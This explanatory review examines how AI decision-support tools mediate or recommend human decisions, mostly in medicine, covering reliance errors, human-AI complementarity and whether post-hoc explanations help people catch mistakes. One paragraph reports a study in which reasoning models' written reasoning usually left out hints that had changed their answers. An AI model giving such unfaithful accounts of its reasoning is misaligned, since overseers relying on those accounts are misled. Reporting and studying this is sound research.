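# AI support for human decisions: mediating information versus after-the-fact explanation

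## What does a decision-support system do, and when can it step in?

A decision-support system is software that helps a person make a decision without making it for them. Hospitals use such systems to check prescriptions and to help read scans, and researchers have built others for pilots who must divert a flight and for people choosing investments. When the software contains AI, it usually gives a recommendation, which is the answer or action it ranks first, and often explains how it produced that answer. Some systems instead select, organise or weigh information about the case while the person is still forming an answer, and leave the answer to them.

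Skin cancer diagnosis shows the difference. A doctor examines a dark, uneven spot on a patient's back and photographs it through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for skin. An image-recognition model can then label the spot "benign" and display the features that support this diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool of this kind with 76 dermatologists. Each sorted 16 photographs into melanomas and ordinary moles, first with only the predicted diagnosis, then with written reasons and highlighted regions as well.

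*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sort of image model differently. In its web tool, EvaSkan, the doctor uploads the photograph and picks one of seven possible diagnoses, such as melanoma. The tool then lists features it has detected, each with a positive or negative number showing how strongly it supports or counts against melanoma. The doctor can work through the other six diagnoses in the same way, and the tool never recommends a diagnosis.

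A diagnostic model needs little change to present evidence instead of a diagnosis. Le and colleagues kept the network that processes the photograph and replaced only the final step, which turns detected features into a diagnosis, with a calculation of evidence. On 140 test photographs, the altered model classified about as well as the original. On F1, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 80.6 against the original's 80.3 with one network and 75.8 against 77.1 with another. A hospital that wants evidence instead of a verdict therefore doesn't have to accept a much weaker model. These scores measure the model working alone, so they don't show whether doctors make better decisions when given evidence.

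Researchers call an explanation post-hoc, or after-the-fact, when it comes after the output it explains. The term refers only to timing, so a post-hoc explanation can be accurate or can misdescribe what the model did. Chanda and colleagues contrast post-hoc methods with models that are built to be understandable, such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. A doctor using either kind of system may hardly notice the difference, because both show the reasons alongside a finished diagnosis.

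### How the field arrived at two designs

Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) reports that people often ignored advice from early AI decision-support systems because they distrusted it, or followed it blindly when it was wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had written about such "disuse" and "misuse" of automation in 1997. Designers had assumed that people would consider the recommendations and follow them when they should. Researchers proposed explanations as a remedy: William Swartout and Johanna Moore discussed them in 1993 for expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge, and the US defence research agency DARPA later ran a programme on explainable AI. Miller reads the experiments as showing that explanations had little effect on decisions in many cases, though not all, partly because people did not engage with them.

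The alternatives go by several names, and "mediating design" is an umbrella term for them. In *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) built on an old finding that people are bad at passively supervising automation that usually works. They proposed that software should help people reason forward from the facts to an answer, whereas a recommendation makes them reason backward from an answer to see whether it holds. Miller proposed evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven support, which gives evidence for and against each option the person considers. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) described process-oriented support, which helps with whatever part of a decision people find hardest. They treat evaluative AI as the case where the hard part is generating and comparing hypotheses. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under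 Uncertainty* (2026) groups evaluative and process-oriented support with "reflective" tools that present arguments for and against the AI's advice.

### Where each design enters a decision

A decision includes more than the moment of choosing. The economist Herbert Simon divided it into three phases: intelligence (noticing the problem and gathering information), design (structuring the problem and finding alternatives) and choice. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) still uses these phases. Many airlines teach their pilots a more detailed sequence called FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash stands for a pause to reflect before deciding. For the spot on the patient's back, the steps up to the choice are roughly as follows.

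1. Noticing the need: the patient mentions the spot, or a new photograph differs from last year's.
2. Finding options: the doctor thinks of possible diagnoses, and of possible actions such as leaving the spot alone, watching it or taking a biopsy.
3. Gathering facts: how long has it been there, does it itch or bleed, has the patient had skin cancer before?
4. Judging outcomes: how likely is melanoma, and what would follow if the doctor left it?
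5. Weighing values: how much do a scar and a worrying wait matter against a small chance of missing a cancer?
6. Choosing.

People go back and forth between these steps. An odd answer about bleeding may bring a new diagnosis into play.

A system that recommends a decision works through the options, facts and likelihoods itself, then presents its recommendation just before the doctor chooses. The doctor sees the recommendation and, if it comes with an explanation, some of the reasons for it. A mediating design can step in much earlier. Miller's mock-up of a skin cancer tool narrows seven diagnoses to three likely ones, then lists the evidence for and against each. Other tools help with the facts. Zhang and colleagues describe one that directs pathologists to the parts of a huge tissue image that might contain tumour, without showing how the model classified them. They also describe a proposed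 redesign of a sepsis tool that would suggest which laboratory tests would reduce the doctor's uncertainty most.

Miller rated five designs against six things that good decision support should do, and gave none of them credit for helping people work out how much each outcome matters to those it affects. The ratings are reasoned judgement, not experimental results, but it is telling that Miller, who proposed evaluative AI, gave even that design no credit here.

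Chatbots are harder to classify by when they step in, because one program can help at any step of a decision. Eigner and Händler list ways in which large language models might clarify a vague problem, summarise sources, propose alternatives or compare options against criteria, but they don't test whether these uses improve decisions. Their list does imply that users partly determine the design of the support they get. For example, a doctor who types "what is this?" gets a recommendation, while asking "what would count against melanoma here?" produces something closer to evaluative AI.

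### Before, during or after the person's own judgement

Zhang and colleagues built both designs for airline pilots who might have to divert, and tested them with 32 professionals. In the recommendation version, the pilot selects the type of emergency and the screen then marks up to three airports as the best options. The mediating version also runs during normal flight, before anyone knows there will be a decision to make. It keeps a table of surrounding airports up to date and marks possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red, but does not recommend any airport.

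Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, observe that an early recommendation can help a person get started and bring fresh ideas, but can also anchor them to the system's answer. If help comes too late, the person has already settled on a plan and finds it hard to take in anything that does not fit. Zhang and Reicherts suggest that the best moment is when someone has a rough idea and is still working out its pros and cons. This advice rests on a few of their own studies, mostly with pilots and investors, so it is better treated as a sensible starting point than as a rule.

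Clinicians disagree about when a decision-support system should step in. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 professionals who detect melanoma, most of them in Australia and New Zealand. Some pictured AI as an expert guide before the decision, some as one tool among many during it, some as a check afterwards, and some as a second opinion in the few cases they could not resolve. Experienced clinicians typically trusted their own judgement and used the software to confirm it. Novices might gain more from a guide, but they are also less likely to notice when it is wrong, and the interviewees saw no easy solution to this problem.

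A mediating design gives people material for an answer while they are still working on one. Timing alone does not separate the two designs, because a recommendation can also come before the person has answered. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a trial in which AI suggestions appeared while doctors were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. Designers can also hold a recommendation back until the person has answered, which is one of a group of interface rules called cognitive forcing.

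### The two questions a user faces

Anyone who decides with the help of software has to work out what is true of the case and whether the software is right. Miller describes these as two separate pieces of reasoning. In the first, the person tries to explain the patient's spot, and the candidate explanations are diseases. In the second, the person tries to explain the software's output, and the candidates are facts about the software, such as which parts of the photograph it used.

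An explanation attached to a recommendation mainly helps the doctor judge the tool. The doctor learns why the model put out "benign" and must then work out what that implies about the spot. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann call this supervision a secondary task, and point out that the decision is in effect made twice, first by the software and then by the person who checks it. Evidence for and against each diagnosis helps the doctor judge the case directly.

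EvaSkan's evidence can still be wrong, for example if it registers regular pigmentation where the pigment is irregular, and somebody has to catch the error. A skin cancer prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) lets the doctor correct the evidence that the AI has extracted, and the suggested diagnoses change accordingly. The doctor can then check smaller pieces. A dermatologist can see whether a spot's pigment is irregular, but cannot see in the same way whether "benign" is correct. The numbers beside each feature are harder to check by eye.

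Pilots also had a question that fits neither heading well. In the aviation study, 17 of the 32 wanted to know exactly what a figure covered, for example whether the fuel left at an airport included the final reserve. Only three asked why the system had made a certain recommendation. The pilots worried less about whether the software was right than about whether it was measuring what they had in mind.

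Benk and Miller (2026) argue in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that when an AI gives a recommendation, people mix up judging the advice with judging the case, so a match reported by the AI changes how much evidence they think is enough. This is dangerous when the stakes are high. But recommendations can be a reasonable trade-off when a tool is right more often than its user and there are thousands of small decisions to make, because deciding only whether to trust the tool saves a lot of work. Miller accepts that recommendations may be the best choice for decisions at scale.

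### Right advice, wrong advice

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured both by asking people whether the price of a used car was reasonable or too high. They chose the cars so that the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Sixty participants saw the advice with no explanation, and their decisions divided like this:

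| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance: 50.8% | Under-reliance: 24.2% |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: 14.1% | Correct rejection: 10.9% |

Participants rejected about a third of the AI's right advice and accepted more than half of its wrong advice. Under-reliance looks like the bigger fault because there was three times as much right advice as wrong advice. Participants were correct 61.8% of the time, whereas accepting all the advice would have made them correct 75% of the time. They would have scored better by trusting the AI more, but that would not have made them better at spotting its mistakes.

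When there are more than two possible answers, as with seven diagnoses, the table doesn't show whether people who rejected wrong advice chose the right answer. It also doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, since a person who already thought the price reasonable counts as accepting advice that agrees. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed had people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Some researchers then define over-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when someone starts with the right answer and gives it up for a wrong one, so two studies can report "over-reliance" and be measuring different things.

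Automation bias and algorithm aversion may explain these errors. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of searching carefully for information oneself. Mosier and colleagues' definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers errors of commission (acting on a wrong instruction) and omission (missing a problem because the machine did not flag it). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reported both. Correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software.

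Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, so the size of the drop may be different in a real clinic.

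Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would have accepted from a human. It is easy to over-diagnose, because a count of rejections doesn't separate dislike of computers from good reasons to disagree. One general practitioner told Partridge and colleagues that "AI can't put the lesion into the context of the patient", and a doctor who overrules the software because of something in the patient's history may have relevant information that the software lacks.

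The table's categories apply only when the system gives a recommendation that the user can accept or reject. EvaSkan gives none, so a doctor who uses it and diagnoses melanoma fits none of them. That doctor can still rely too heavily on a wrong piece of evidence, or overlook a feature that the tool failed to list, which is effectively an omission error. To find these mistakes, researchers have to look at the final diagnosis and at how much evidence the doctor needed to reach it.

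## When do a person and an AI decide better together?

Researchers speak of human augmentation when people decide better with an AI than without one. Complementarity, also called synergy, is harder to reach because the person and the AI together must do better than either alone. People in the used-car experiment did not reach it, since they were right less often than the AI that advised them.

If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital may care only about augmentation, which means that the doctor does better with the AI than without it. An organisation that is free to use the person, the AI or both has less reason to pay for both unless the pair is more accurate than either alone.

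### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 effect sizes. The paper used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring can be averaged. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is augmentation, but did not achieve complementarity, because they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

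The average combines widely different results. The pair outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Results also varied by task, with losses for choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain for creating text or images (g = 0.19), though the gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

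Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. If they are right, this would matter a great deal in practice, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain (g = 0.22) is again too uncertain to rely on.

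Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular tool. The review also left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, where working together might help most.

### Results with newer models

Most of those experiments used older AI that sorts or predicts. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The results from 420 papers were much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20. The authors checked only small samples of the agents' work, and the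 models tested are probably older than those people use now because the papers had to be peer-reviewed.

Medical trials show why the missing comparison matters. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it, a clear case of augmentation. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group, so the doctors who used it missed most of what it could have contributed.

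In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much there is to gain from combining people's answers with an AI's. They gave questions on knowledge, long texts and deception to more than 420 people and to the model GPT-5-mini. The model was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of questions. When the researchers chose between the two answers based on each side's stated confidence, accuracy rose from the model's 68.9% to 69.3%.

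In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. Majority votes of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the model 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which to follow would have scored 78.0%. None of the rules they tried for combining the two came close. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

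Showing people three candidate answers from the AI didn't solve the problem. On questions the model got wrong, people who saw these answers were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people working alone. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause. Still, it suggests that assistance can raise or maintain overall accuracy while weakening the independent judgement that made the person useful.

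### Different mistakes, and knowing whom to follow

Complementarity requires the person and the AI to make mistakes on different cases, so that one can correct the other. It also requires some way to tell which of them is right when they disagree.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into exact conditions for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a doctor gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer and then decides, and suppose the doctor never departs from an answer on which both agree. Only disagreements can then change the score:

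- **Human correction:** when the doctor keeps their own answer against the AI, the doctor is right more often than wrong. Otherwise the pair cannot beat the AI.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the doctor switches to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong. Otherwise the pair cannot beat the doctor.

Together these conditions are necessary and sufficient for complementarity. The proof consists mostly of counting correct answers. Compared with the AI alone, the pair gains one correct answer each time the doctor rightly overrules the AI and loses one each time the doctor wrongly overrules it. Counting the doctor's right and wrong switches to the AI's answer in the same way gives the comparison with the doctor alone.

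Campagner and colleagues checked the conditions against seven clinical datasets. The last two columns count decisions in which the doctor and the AI had disagreed.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own answer: right / wrong | Switched to AI: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
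| Gut bleeding, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Small-bowel inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

Switching to the AI's answer helped in all seven. The four failures all occurred because doctors who kept their own answer were wrong more often than right, and in all four the AI was stronger than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

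Going by the counts, though, the doctors in the knee study did worse than the AI mainly because they ignored good advice. They rarely accepted bad advice, keeping 202 of the 223 correct answers that the AI contradicted. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched in only 46 of 284 cases. The other three failures show the same pattern.

A person who relies poorly on an AI can still decide better with it than either would alone. In the colitis study, doctors rejected right advice about twice as often as they accepted it (345 times against 174), yet the pair did better than the doctors or the AI alone because the doctors caught so many of the AI's errors. The X-ray doctors violated the assumption that people keep an answer the AI agrees with. They changed such answers 26 times, 16 of them for the worse, but their other corrections outweighed the harm. Several of the seven studies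 used a simulated AI, and all asked for the doctor's answer first, so the pattern may differ where the advice comes first.

People may struggle to judge when to follow the AI and when to trust their own judgment because most experiments give them no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice, and only ten papers included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. Joint performance relative to the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. The idea still deserves a direct test, because a radiologist who never learns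 how past disagreements with the software turned out can hardly know when to overrule it.

### When both have seen the same evidence

Even a person who knows exactly how accurate the AI is can do a poor job of combining its advice with their own judgment. Suppose a doctor thinks a disease is as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The AI reports evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning the evidence is four times as likely if the patient has the disease as if they don't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

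The doctor has also noticed a symptom with a likelihood ratio of 3, and multiplies the AI's odds of 4 to 1 by 3 to get 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92. But the AI had already counted that symptom. Its other evidence contributed a factor of only 4 ÷ 3, about 1.33. Combining that with the symptom gives 3 × 1.33, or odds of 4 to 1, so the correct probability is still 0.80. A doctor who starts treatment at a probability of 0.90 would treat this patient only because the symptom was counted twice.

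Multiplying is correct when the evidence is separate. If the doctor also knows something the AI does not, such as a family history that doubles the odds, they rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give a more dramatic example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and a second flag from independent evidence raises it to 83.1%.

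The doctor therefore needs to know what the AI's advice is based on. A list of evidence can show this, but a recommendation alone does not, which is one reason it matters which facts the AI shows.

Amin and colleagues call the mistake correlation neglect and build a general model around it. The person and the AI each draw on a pool of clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who combined everything perfectly could never do worse by seeing the AI's advice. Someone who treats it as fully independent faces four possible situations:

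- **Augmentation:** the person decides better with the AI than without it.
- **Impairment:** the person decides worse with the AI, because double counting does more harm than the new information does good.
- **Complementarity:** the person with the AI beats both the person alone and the AI alone.
- **Automation:** the AI alone does best.

Whether the result is impairment, complementarity, or a case where the AI should decide alone depends on the overlap and on the precision of the AI's information. In the paper's example, the person's information is exactly as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. With 67% overlap, the paper's formulas give impairment until the AI's information is about 0.68 times as precise as the person's, then complementarity up to about 1.10 times, after which the AI should decide alone. With 45% overlap, there is no impairment, and complementarity lasts until about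 1.55 times. Above 75% overlap, complementarity never occurs.

An AI that knows things its user doesn't can be more useful than a more accurate one that repeats what the user already knows. Amin and colleagues recommend training systems to predict what people miss. Their model also implies that automation will eventually be the better choice as AI improves, but this assumes that people keep making the same mistake instead of learning to correct it. They have not yet measured how much human and AI knowledge overlap in real workplaces.

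### When checking is not worth the effort

People may also follow an AI they know is less accurate than themselves, because thinking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when this is rational. If checking takes 1 unit of effort and being right instead of wrong is worth 10 units, it makes sense to accept advice from an AI up to 10 percentage points less accurate. Better explanations would not remove this incentive unless they also made checking easier.

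The researchers tested a remedy with 180 people who classified distorted images under time pressure. One group earned a flat payment for each correct answer. Another earned less per answer plus a bonus for each image they classified correctly on their own. A third could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI was unsure.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's advice without trying | Accuracy |
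|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Offering a bonus for independent work on every image led many participants to cheat by choosing to "solve" an image and then entering the AI's answer. The targeted bonus worked better, and it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that suited people more than the AI. But participants found it more demanding and finished fewer images in the five minutes, so they probably got slightly fewer right in total. An employer would have to decide whether one extra point of accuracy is worth the slower work.

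### Should the AI simply decide alone?

When an AI is far more accurate than a person, the person may only add errors. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor is right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 23 cases, and the AI will be right in 19 of those. To improve on the AI, the doctor must overrule more of its wrong answers than its right ones. This can add at most four correct answers, and a doctor who always keeps their own answer would gain those four but lose 19.

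The pooled experiments fit this worry. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that on decision tasks where the AI is already stronger, people have repeatedly made results worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. *Humanwashing* (2026) disputes the common claim that putting a human "in the loop" automatically brings oversight and better performance, and adds that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That last claim goes too far, because the 2024 review found that pairs with a stronger AI did worse than that AI alone, and such pairs could still be more accurate than pairs with a weaker AI. In fact, people gained most over working alone when the AI was stronger than they were.

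One reply is that people have information the AI lacks, like the general practitioner who could consider a skin lesion in the context of the patient. Experiments with written cases leave out such knowledge, so they probably understate what a doctor adds when seeing real patients. This argument is weaker when the doctor could type the missing fact into the system for the AI to use.

People can also help in unusual cases, when they know something the AI doesn't. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's regular trip to the cinema and fails in the week he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. But people treat too many cases as exceptions. In the knee study, doctors who overruled the AI were wrong more often than right, so letting them make exceptions freely would not have helped. A doctor who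 can name a specific fact that the AI lacks has a much better case for overruling it than one who merely disagrees.

Accountability can be a reason to involve a person even when that person does not make decisions more accurate. Patients may reasonably want someone who must answer for a decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. But someone can be responsible for a system without reviewing every case, for example by deciding where the hospital uses it and auditing its errors. Requiring a doctor to approve every result gives the hospital someone to blame, but it does not improve decisions if the doctor cannot tell which results are wrong.

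A compromise is to let the AI settle the cases it handles well and pass the rest to a person. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better joint results, but they did not test whether it caused the improvement. The approach depends on identifying which cases to pass on, which current systems do poorly. Xu and colleagues found that the model's confidence looked much the same whether its answer was right or wrong, so the AI would fail to pass on many errors that a person could have caught.

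## Do explanations given after a recommendation help people spot its errors?

An AI's explanation might reveal errors that its stated confidence doesn't. If the AI cites an "irregular border" but the dermatologist sees a spot with a smooth edge, she has reason to doubt the diagnosis. This works only if the explanation looks different when the advice is wrong, and if the user notices the difference.

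### How software produces an explanation

Many tools use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input, or feature, contributed to a recommendation. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. For a loan application, it might vary the income and the loan size and then show that income mattered most. LIME works with any model because it needs only inputs and outputs, but its formula describes the model only for cases close to the one it explains.

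SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in 2017, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP adds features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the model's prediction, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose a skin model's output for melanoma depends on two features, A (an irregular border) and B (several colours). The output is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.3 with only A, 0.4 with only B and 0.9 with both.

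| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A enters first | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| B enters first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The two credits add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. But A alone adds just 0.1, and B alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.4, more than half of the effect, appears only when both features are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them.

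This matters if the doctor finds a mistake. Suppose a stray hair made a smooth border look irregular. A doctor who sees that the border contributed 0.3 might subtract it from 0.9 and get 0.6, which still points to melanoma. But without the border, the model's output would be 0.4. An attribution that is correct by its own definition can therefore mislead the doctor about how much the mistake changed the output.

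Models usually need a value for every input, so they can't run with a feature missing. SHAP substitutes values from other cases and calculates how far each feature moved the output from the average. Its results therefore depend partly on which cases the developers chose for comparison.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have changed the output, such as a higher income that would have got a refused loan approved. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built several kinds of explanation for the same loan model. The counterfactual version showed three altered applications with the changes highlighted. Other versions showed SHAP credits as bars, the three most similar applications in the training data, or an if-then rule that matched the model's predictions with high probability.

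For photographs, a saliency map highlights the regions that most influenced the output. It shows the doctor which part of the spot mattered, but not whether the output depended on its colour, its edge or something irrelevant such as a ruler.

Language models can write reasons for a recommendation in ordinary sentences, whether the recommendation is their own or another model's. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an image classifier to make the diagnosis and GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to write reasons for it. GPT-4V could describe features of the photograph that fitted the diagnosis, but its description didn't show how the classifier had reached that diagnosis.

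### Do the explanations describe what the model did?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that no explanation of a complex model can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would then need the original. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models, so a doctor could not use such explanations to tell a good model from a useless one.

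Explanations can also be unstable. LIME randomly alters copies of the case it is explaining, so two runs on the same case can produce different reasons. Two almost identical patients can also receive different explanations even when the model's output barely differs between them. Developers can average many runs to get a more consistent explanation, but it can still misrepresent how the model reached its output.

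*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations can be useful even though they only approximate the model. Human experts often can't describe how they actually reached a judgement, yet colleagues rely on their explanations. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. The paper cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs did.

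The best evidence that these explanations help comes from a study of radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Julian Senoner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted regions of the X-ray than when it gave advice without an explanation. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

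Rudin's argument shows that an explanation must leave something out, but an incomplete explanation can still be useful. To catch errors, a doctor needs an explanation that includes whatever went wrong, and the X-ray study suggests that this is possible. Hatherley and colleagues' comparison with human experts is less convincing. They reply to worries about over-reliance by noting that human explanations also breed overconfidence, which is true but is no reason for a hospital to add another source of it. They also think explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions, but this bears on responsibility more than on accuracy.

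A language model's written reasons can misrepresent how an answer was reached, even when the same model gave the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out what had caused it. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

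Faithfulness is also different from being right about the patient. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) reproduces GPT-4's reasons for one diagnosis. The patient had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and growths elsewhere. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye, and listed "pathological confirmation" among its reasons. But the case description includes no test result, only the fact that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue. A doctor who noticed this might distrust the correct diagnosis.

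### What an explanation adds to the advice

Most of the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People who received explained advice did better than people with no help (g = 0.52, 4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received advice without an explanation (g = 0.09, 7,706 participants). If people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanation would add less than one point.

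The true gain may be even smaller. In studies with a low risk of bias, the measured gain was 0.05, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias. Haag found no reliable difference between kinds of explanation. The averages were 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Results still varied between studies, so a particular explanation could help with a particular task.

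The results for dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study seem more hopeful. In one part of the study, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) rose from 84.0% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 86.3% with explanations. Novices and experts gained about equally. But the dermatologists always saw the explained diagnoses second, so practice may account for some of the gain. Haag left out studies in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because learning in one condition can carry over to the next.

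Counterfactuals did better in Cau and Spano's experiment than in the pooled results. In the experiment, 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications, and the AI was right on five of them. The researchers had predicted that feature attribution would help most, but it didn't reliably raise accuracy. Counterfactuals came closer (p = .0149) but also missed the .01 threshold, which the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses.

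An unplanned analysis found a clearer gain from counterfactuals (p = .0015). It also suggested that the gain depended on whether the AI was right, but the results don't make clear whether people caught more of its errors. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions. Showing that counterfactuals help would take another experiment designed to test them.

Spitzer and colleagues found a larger benefit from written reasons. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasons were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer. The researchers concluded that the reasons helped radiologists find and correct errors.

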